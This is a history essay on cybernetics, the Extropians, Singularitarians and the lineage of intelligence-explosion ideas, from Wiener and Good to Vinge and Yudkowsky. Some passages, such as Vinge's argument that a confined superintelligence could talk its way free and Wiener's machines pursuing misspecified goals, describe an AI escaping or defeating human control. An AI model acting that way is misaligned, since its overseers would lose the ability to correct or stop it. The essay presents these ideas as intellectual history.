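# Cybernetic and Singularitarian communities: a history of their norms, funders and public voices

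## Who the Singularitarians were and what they believed

The Singularitarians were a small movement of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They expected people to create minds smarter than their own, probably within a few decades, and they thought that anyone who saw this coming should help bring it about. They organised on internet mailing lists. Most of their ideas came from the Extropians, an optimistic and at first libertarian circle that Max More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988. Their leading figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute in 2000.

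Neither group looked important at the time. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to escape the limits of biology and move out to the stars. Some thirty years later, company heads and legislators argue over questions that the Extropians used to argue over by email, such as whether machines will soon outthink people and whether anyone could control them. A history of these communities has to explain how that happened. The Extropians discussed these questions early, but they may not have influenced the people who discuss them now. If machines were going to become capable anyway, company heads and legislators might have come to the same questions on their own.

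Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the biological limits of human bodies and minds. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, but the movement's usage owes more to Max More. The glossary that More (2001) compiled defines an Extropian as a transhumanist who seeks to overcome human limits and live indefinitely, and gives "hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians.

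Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, an AGI would have as much common sense as any human, and so would cope as well with surprises. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested counting a mind as superintelligent if it is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the dispute over the Singularity concerns how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, and whether that step would be an existential risk.

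### From Ulam's recollection to Good's argument

The term "singularity" is usually traced to an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity.

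Later writers have put a lot of weight on this one sentence, which doesn't mention machines. Ulam was summarising a conversation with von Neumann, not quoting him, so it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the obituary to Robert Oppenheimer with a warning that he had written it in haste. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam attributed this mistake to a view of history that was too exclusively rational.

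The Singularitarians' idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long and take control (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good (1959) added a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that once a machine was good enough at designing machines, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He said it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

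The better-known version is six years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and most of what he promised to discuss was a theory of how the brain works. The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
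2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

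The first two steps are a definition and something close to a truism, and the third follows from them. The fourth is harder to justify. Chalmers supplies part of the reasoning: if people built the first such machine, and it can design something better than the best machine people can design, then it can design something better than itself. This explains how the process starts, but not how large each improvement will be. If every gain is harder to find than the last, the explosion could stall.

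Good also had to assume that someone could build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build a human-level machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. His argument depends quite heavily on this guess about engineering.

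Chalmers's version of the argument has three premises: there will be AI of human level, it will lead to AI above human level, and that will lead to superintelligence. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate effort at prevention. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across systems, which a critic might well deny.

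He separates all this from a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky took up in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by whoever does it. Once computers do the work themselves, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would become infinite after four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but it does not obviously rule out a very large increase in a short time.

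Bostrom and Chalmers both quote Good's famous paragraph but stop just before its final condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most authors do the same. The omission makes the paragraph read as a promise, although Good made the benefits depend on a problem of control that he expected the machine itself to solve.

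Good later became much more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. The note is very unlikely to have influenced anyone in the 1990s, since nobody read it aloud at the award ceremony he wrote it for, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, in papers that Good's former assistant handed over.

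### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this sense of "singularity" to a 1983 article he wrote for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge (1993) set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

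Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, whose progress had been remarkably steady, and Vinge based his timing mainly on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but none was.

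Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought that prediction would fail once superhuman intelligence arrived. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals, and human models of the future would stop working. Vinge cited Ulam's account of von Neumann using the word, but noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential.

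He accepted that the Singularity might never happen. If the brain had far more computing power than most people supposed, or if the philosophers who doubted machine minds were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever develop a mind. But if the Singularity was possible, he thought it was unavoidable, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail, since a person whose jailers thought a million times more slowly could, over years of his own time, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would build machines without them.

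Two of these three arguments depend on rivalry, and they are much weaker if the rivals can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. Vinge dismissed that possibility rather quickly. Other members of the Extropian circle found further weaknesses when they debated his essay in 1998.

Vinge's essay is darker than its reputation among technological optimists might suggest. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome, and not necessarily the worst, since superhuman machines might treat people the way people treat animals. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure because enhanced people would still have the competitive instincts they evolved with. He thought people could not stop the Singularity, but they would be the ones to start it and might be able to choose its initial conditions.

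The meaning of "Singularity" soon broadened. More's glossary defines it as a period when self-guided evolution speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it, with AI as only one of several possible causes. Yudkowsky later distinguished three schools, which Chalmers summarises: one about accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; one about a horizon past which nobody can see, associated with Vinge; and one about Good's intelligence explosion. Somebody can accept any one of these and doubt the other two, and many arguments about "the Singularity" are between people who mean different things by it.

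### From believer to activist

According to *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of the Extropian glossary, Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky later used the word for someone working to bring about the Singularity. He was already thinking about presentation in 1996. *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a reply by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quotes him advising others to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because they were packaging "the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

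In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list to the Extropians. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described its members as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He complained that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that the people talking had no resources to do it with. The new list's rules barred discussion of philosophy and ethics, except for a brief objection of principle to a specific proposal. They also barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable at all. Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He thought the pool of candidates had too many brains and too little money, so he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

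On 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) formally redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Believing that one will happen was no longer enough. Activism was one of four principles that Yudkowsky treated as part of the definition. Another concerned the Singularity itself, though he accepted a wide range of views about what it would be like. A third required the Singularity to be a natural event caused by technology, with no mysticism in the engineering. The fourth, which he called globalism, required a Singularity for everyone. This excluded anyone who hoped to be the first person to copy their mind into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind, but someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity "and go on to better things" could qualify if they accepted that it would exterminate them too.

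Plus had defined a Singularitarian as someone who believed a forecast. Yudkowsky's new definition described an activist who also thought the outcome desirable, and a person could accept the forecast without sharing that judgement. Yudkowsky himself soon became much more worried about the outcome.

Singularitarians stayed close to the wider transhumanist community. Gordon Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ*, told newcomers to read the transhumanists' FAQ first. They never quite settled on a name. In September 2000 members were discussing a vote on whether to call themselves "Singularians" instead. When someone proposed "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over anyone. Kurzweil later used "Singularitarian" for anyone who had understood the Singularity and reflected on what it meant for their own life,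 which brought the word close to its earlier meaning of someone who believed in the Singularity. By 2014, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians.

### The groups and the evidence about them

The Singularitarians were one link in a longer chain, and many people belonged to several of these groups at once:

- **1940s:** the cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines
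- **1986:** the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology
- **1988:** the Extropians
- **1998:** the World Transhumanist Association
- **1999–2000:** the Singularitarian list and the Singularity Institute (since January 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI)
- **2006–2009:** the rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to practise better reasoning
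- **From about 2009:** effective altruism, which tries to find where money and work do the most good
- **2010–2021:** the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic
- **Since 2022:** effective accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, and campaigners who want to halt it

The evidence for this history is uneven. The best evidence for the 1990s is the mailing-list archives, which preserve what people wrote at the time but not what they said in private. Tax filings show how much money American nonprofits received, but much less about why donors gave it. The personal detail comes from memoirs and press reports, whose writers usually wanted to tell a good story. Professional historians began studying the subject late.

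Much of the writing is also by interested parties. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his history lists him among those who had given reasons to expect human-level AI by the middle of this century. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, although Barrat points out that Good never used the term. The line from von Neumann through Good to Vinge is partly a later construction by Vinge and his readers.

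Opponents also trace long lineages. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that together they drive the pursuit of AGI. The safest way to check either kind of account is to read what people wrote at the time, although those sources can be inconsistent. Yudkowsky's announcement of the Singularitarian list, for example, gives its launch date as both 11 April and 11 March.

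## Cybernetics and the first technological futurists, 1943 to 1989

The central idea of the cyberneticians, the first group in the chain, was feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. The heating then changes the next measurement. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction works against the error that prompted it.

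A correction that is too strong can make the error grow. Suppose a controller checks a room once an hour and shifts the temperature by *k* times the error, so that the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold is 2 degrees too cold after an hour and 1 degree too cold after two. If *k* is 1.5, the room overshoots to 2 degrees too warm, swings back to 1 degree too cold, and eventually settles. If *k* is 2.5, it goes from 4 degrees too cold to 6 too warm, then to 9 too cold, and the swings keep growing.

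During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

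*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) treated purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by error, meaning the gap between where a thing is and the state it is heading for. Scientists had distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to need a cause that came after its effect, as if a torpedo were turning now because of a collision that had not happened yet. The error exists in the present, so it can steer the torpedo without a future cause. By this test a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. A clock was made for a purpose but has none itself, because its movement has no final state to reach.

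The definition applied to animals as well as machines, and it suggested hypotheses that physiologists could test. Patients with damage to the cerebellum may spill a glass of water because the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in a machine that over-corrects, and proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They admitted that their idea of purpose was rather vague, since it covered any behaviour that an observer might interpret as directed to a goal. People arguing about dangerous machines have often missed that this idea of purpose did not require a machine to want anything.

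### The Macy conferences

Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, presented these ideas in May 1942 at a small meeting on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who attended, later said she had been too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth. Ten conferences followed between 1946 and 1953, nine in a New York hotel and the last in Princeton. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* traces them to the enthusiasm at the 1942 meeting.

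The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for the cybernetics meetings. Kate Macy Ladd had endowed it in 1930 to advance medicine, and its medical officer, Frank Fremont-Smith, wanted to see whether people from different disciplines could work together. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, adds that the CIA sent some of the money for its 1950s mind-control experiments through the same foundation, though he does not connect that money with the meetings.

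About twenty people attended the conferences regularly, including Wiener, von Neumann, Mead, her fellow anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. More than forty guests came too, most only once. Each conference lasted two days and consisted mainly of conversation. The chairman, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, liked to give the floor to whoever he expected to disagree. In his summary for the last meeting, McCulloch said the members' most notable agreement was that they had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". He also warned that the transcripts showed almost nothing of those who had understood and agreed. The first five conferences have no published proceedings, so historians depend heavily on memories and private notes.

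Some guests disliked the meetings. More than a decade after the fifth, the biophysicist Max Delbrück called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist attended any of the meetings. Wiener came to doubt that his statistical methods would work on social problems, because the runs of data on human behaviour were too short.

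The group had no settled name until 1949, when Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Vienna, found the conferences' official title too long and proposed Wiener's word "cybernetics". Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Much of his evidence came from programs that played checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it.

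He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before the brakes are of any use, and a fast machine could finish a task before anyone had grasped what it was doing. An off switch would not be enough, since people would also need the information to know when to use it.

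Delay matters much more if the machine is doing the wrong thing, and Wiener thought it easily might be. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. If a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, and the scoring does not match what the country really wants, it may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a man's wish for £200 by having his son killed at work, so that the employer pays him that sum in consolation. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

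Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote one of the best-known checkers programs, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives an abridged version of the refutation's central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

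Samuel was probably right that a checkers program has no will, but Wiener's bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without one. It carries out its instructions exactly, and the instructions left out something he cared about. The subsidiary intentions Samuel described can also surprise a programmer, who can write a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Samuel's reply is stronger against Wiener's argument elsewhere in the essay that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that machines might come to dominate their owners as a clever Greek slave dominated a dull Roman master. Wiener never explained why a capable machine would come to have interests of its own, as a slave does.

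Good (1962), the statistician who proposed the intelligence explosion, thought the saying that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do "except when it goes wrong" was becoming less convincing now that computers could play checkers and prove theorems. Wiener said in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude. He described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness".

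Samuel did not change his mind. In comments for a mathematician who had sent him one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also thought that Wiener had underestimated computers, which were taking over work that Wiener had considered beyond them. Samuel thus expected more of computers than Wiener did but worried about them less. People who agree that AI will become very capable have continued to disagree about how dangerous it will be.

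The same argument has come back many times. One side says that machines have only the goals people give them, and the other answers that people are bad at stating their goals. Both can be right, and their real disagreement is over how much damage a machine could do before anyone noticed and stopped it. In 1960 there was almost no evidence on that. Wiener's factory owner finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier, but most real owners would have checked their stock and noticed the problem sooner.

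### Amplifiers, cyborgs and a bandwagon

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was more hopeful about machines that outdo their designers. In 1947 he built the Homeostat. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four connected units that sought a pattern of electrical currents able to resist outside disturbance. In a 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", Ashby argued that solving a problem largely means selecting a good answer from many possible ones. He thought a person could specify what would count as a solution and leave the machine to generate possibilities until one met the specification, much as a crane lets a weak person lift a heavy load.

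Ashby knew that how well this works depends on whether the machine can recognise partial success. A machine might have 1,000 switches, each with an even chance of coming up right on each try, and make one try a second. If all the switches must come up right on the same try, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, vastly longer than the age of the universe. If the machine can work on one switch at a time and keep each one once it is right, the average wait is about 2,000 seconds, or a little over half an hour. For many hard problems, nobody knows how to tell which parts of a solution are already right.

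Ashby's amplifier also leaves Wiener's problem unsolved. A person still has to specify the answer, and a more powerful search is more likely to find something that meets the specification in a way nobody wanted. The amplifier also doesn't design its own successor, a step that Good added. Good and Ashby knew each other, and both belonged to the Ratio Club, which met over beer in the basement of a London hospital from 1949 to discuss cybernetics. This does not prove that Good took his argument from Ashby.

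In 1960 Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked at a psychiatric hospital in New York State, applied cybernetics to the human body. Their article "Cyborgs and Space" proposed altering astronauts to suit space instead of surrounding them with an Earth-like environment. The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", meant a person with added devices that would regulate the body automatically, as its own reflexes do, and leave the mind free to explore. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that released drugs at a steady rate. Later transhumanists liked the word, but many used it for any mixture of person and machine, whether or not the machine regulated the body.

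Enthusiasm for computers and information had already far exceeded results. In his popular book *Giant Brains* (1949), Edmund Berkeley predicted that computers would quickly match the human brain and eventually surpass it. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that Berkeley had a broad idea of thinking and that his readers could build a "thinking machine" called Simon from some relays, two light bulbs and two homemade tape readers.

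Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory and attended three of the Macy conferences, worried about the excitement. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) complained that his subject had been "sold, if not oversold", partly through its connection with fashionable fields such as cybernetics. He criticized careless use of information theory but did not dismiss cybernetics itself. He expected some applications in other fields to succeed, but only after slow experimental work. For example, only experiments, not mathematics, could show that a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder. John Pierce, an engineer who knew Shannon, defended the theory against the claims of its admirers, saying that it "is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*).

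### How artificial intelligence displaced cybernetics

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in 1955, in John McCarthy's proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy recalled that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He and his colleagues wanted to program digital computers to solve problems by manipulating symbols, whereas Wiener, Ashby and McCulloch had not thought of programming as the key.

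The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Dartmouth project $7,500. AI researchers got far more money from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them, and ARPA offered to set up an office to support that science if he would run it. McCarthy considered this very lucky. ARPA had new money just when AI researchers were ready to ask for it, and the agency hardly consulted the physicists and mathematicians who might have objected.

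AI also gained a secure place in universities. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon founded the three leading American centres, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon, just as computer science was becoming a discipline. All four were among the first eleven winners of its main prize, the Turing Award. According to Communications of the ACM, AI's leaders drew firm boundaries that excluded some approaches they had inherited from cybernetics.

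Cybernetics had no comparable base. The Soviet government funded it generously, hoping to use it to run a planned economy, and some American officials began to fear a "cybernetics gap". The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964 more because of that fear than because of the Macy meetings. Umpleby, who took his doctorate at the University of Illinois and later became the society's president, reports that university programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died. The leading American centre, von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois, lost its government funding in the early 1970s, when the Mansfield Amendment restricted research money to work with a military purpose. Umpleby also blames the cyberneticians themselves, who had never agreed on fundamentals. After they decided in 1987 to concentrate on "second-order" cybernetics, which studies the observer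 as well as the system observed, the society shrank to about a hundred members.

Research on artificial neural networks was part of cybernetics before AI had a name. Symbolic AI had pushed it aside by the 1970s, but neural networks trained on large amounts of data now dominate AI. The field inherited this technology from cybernetics through engineers and psychologists, and owed little of it to the people who were forecasting a Singularity.

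### Freezers, space colonies and nanotechnology

While cybernetics was losing its place in the universities, people with few ties to it were organising around other technologies. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* studies mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and argues that it contains three partly conflicting ideas of how a posthuman future would come about. The groups began separately, although several people moved between them.

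Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, privately published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962. He proposed freezing people at death so that future doctors might repair both the damage that killed them and the damage from freezing. He presented this as a bet, since even a small chance of revival is more than a buried person has. The bet depended on an organisation keeping the bodies frozen for decades, and one of the earliest such organisations, the Cryonics Society of California, let bodies thaw in a cemetery vault during the 1970s.

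F. M. Esfandiary, a novelist and the son of an Iranian diplomat, taught at the New School in New York and took the name FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He rejected both left and right in favour of "up", and used "transhuman" for people in transition to a posthuman condition. He died in 2000, and a cryonics company froze his body. His circle has a well-documented link to the Extropians through Natasha Vita-More, who belonged to it in Los Angeles and became one of their leading figures.

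Other enthusiasts wanted people to live in space. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill argued in 1974 that they could do so in huge rotating habitats built from lunar material, and the L5 Society formed the next year to campaign for them. Eric Drexler worked on O'Neill's ideas as a student at MIT before turning to nanotechnology. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules. The book also discussed AI and the revival of frozen patients, and Minsky wrote its foreword. Drexler warned that runaway replicators could destroy life on Earth, and he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. Later campaigners for AI safety made much the same case for early preparation.

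Nanotechnology then became a large field, but not the one Drexler had described. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every nearby atom, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosomes in every living cell already build proteins with molecular precision. In 2003 Smalley replied that such biological machines work in water and can make only a limited range of products, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

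Ribosomes show that some molecular machines can build things, but not that one could build nearly everything. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that nobody had published a technical critique that found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But Bostrom was sympathetic to Drexler, and a design with no known flaws can still be impossible to build in practice. Bostrom also noted that research funding had reached billions of dollars, and that little of the work fitted Drexler's vision. Although Drexler had brought the field some of its early publicity, chemists had good reason to keep their distance from him, since public fear of self-copying machines could have threatened the funding of ordinary materials research. McCarthy had avoided Wiener for partly similar reasons.

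### The global brain

Many supposed links between cybernetics and the later groups are only resemblances. Wiener's bottle factory, for instance, is much like the examples the Singularity Institute later used, but people can notice independently that literal-minded servants are dangerous, and Wiener himself took the idea from folk tales. The Principia Cybernetica Project is the clearest organisational link.

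Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and dissident who had emigrated to New York, started the project in 1989 with the American systems scientist Cliff Joslyn. Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels soon joined them as an editor. They wanted to develop a complete philosophy based on cybernetics and evolution, and to write it together over computer networks as a set of linked documents. They put the project on the World Wide Web in 1993.

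Turchin's main idea was the "metasystem transition", in which a new level of control forms over systems that used to act separately, as when single cells became parts of animals. The project's members thought that people and computers might be going through a similar change, with the internet as the nervous system of a "global brain". In the mid-1990s Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen tried out a small piece of it, a network of 150 common English nouns whose links grew stronger as visitors followed them. The links came to reflect which words people associate with each other.

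A global brain resembles Vinge's suggestion that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Unlike with Good's ultraintelligent machine, intelligence would grow gradually across a whole society, and people would remain part of it. By the late 1990s, proponents of the two ideas were competing for some of the same readers. An invitation connects Heylighen with the Extropians' 1998 debate about the Singularity.

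## The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association, 1988 to 2008

People who wanted to freeze the dead, settle space or develop molecular nanotechnology had mostly belonged to separate societies. In the 1990s the Extropians brought many of them together and gave them a shared philosophy, most of which Max More wrote. He grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied at Oxford. According to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor while he was there. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and changed his surname to More to remind himself to keep improving.

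More soon began working with another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder, and in 1988 they started a magazine called *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) puts the first issue at 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991. Most accounts date the Extropy Institute to 1992, although its closing letter, *Next Steps* (Extropy Institute, 2006), gives 1990.

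In a comment on the newsletter The Roots of Progress, More recalled that the founders had started "with no money". When McClellan visited in 1995, the institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More said it was just scraping by. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. The list probably mattered more than the institute because email cost almost nothing. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one.

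Some of them did meet at the institute's conferences. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* contains the programmes of the first five, from 1994 to 2001. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the second keynote, on why Freud was "the First Good AI Theorist", and Eric Drexler gave the third. The first conference had a panel on avoiding dogmatism. The fifth had one on how to make a superintelligence friendly, with Eliezer Yudkowsky among the speakers and his Singularity Institute among the sponsors.

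### Five principles

More kept revising his statement of the movement's values, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) was already version 3.0. Version 2.6, from 1995, had five principles, which More described as principles of action as well as belief:

- *Boundless expansion* meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and room to grow beyond the Earth. Members were supposed to treat every limit as open to challenge, including limits on natural resources. When pollution came up, More told McClellan that private owners should have the oceans and the air, so that polluters would have to pay.
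- *Self-transformation* asked members to improve their own minds and bodies, and to take pride in learning from their errors. Some took new names, such as Jay Prime Positive, and some tried "smart drugs". Romana Machado, who fixed software bugs at Apple, recommended five steps: look after your mind, look after your body, plan your finances, learn to defend yourself and get a cryonics contract.
- *Dynamic optimism* allowed members to acknowledge a problem but not to dwell on it. One group in Los Angeles discussed a cable news programme that would report discoveries instead of disasters.
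- *Intelligent technology* meant using science to overcome natural limits, and enjoying the shock of the new. Machado gave away a program, Stego, that hid private information inside harmless-looking data.
- *Spontaneous order* meant preferring arrangements that grow out of voluntary choices, as market prices do, to plans imposed from above. Version 2.6 named democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, as something society was evolving away from. It also asked members for tolerance and self-restraint.

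These norms could conflict, because More wanted members both to follow reason wherever it led and to dismiss gloom. A member who concluded that some technology would probably kill everyone would struggle to do both. More answered that optimism should be critical and take the world as it is. Even so, bad news is awkward to deliver in a group that prizes good cheer. Hughes found that the list did occasionally discuss catastrophes, but that members generally dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards.

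### How members argued

According to More, Extropians accepted no person, institution or book as a final authority. On the mailing list, this meant an unknown programmer could contradict a professor, and many did. Bostrom, who took part, conceded that the quality varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best discussions were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals.

The early years of the Extropians mailing list are hard to check. Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the list's most respected members, recalled in 2006 that its archives had been kept under a policy of "quasi-secrecy", and that much of the discussion was lost as a result (quoted in CryptoCoinsNews). The volume of messages also varied widely. An archive index, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, or more than fifty a day. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) reproduces the official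 figures for a period of less than two weeks in 1994, when 21 people sent 24 messages. Wilson joked that the list had gone quiet since Tim May, a prominent advocate of encryption, had left it.

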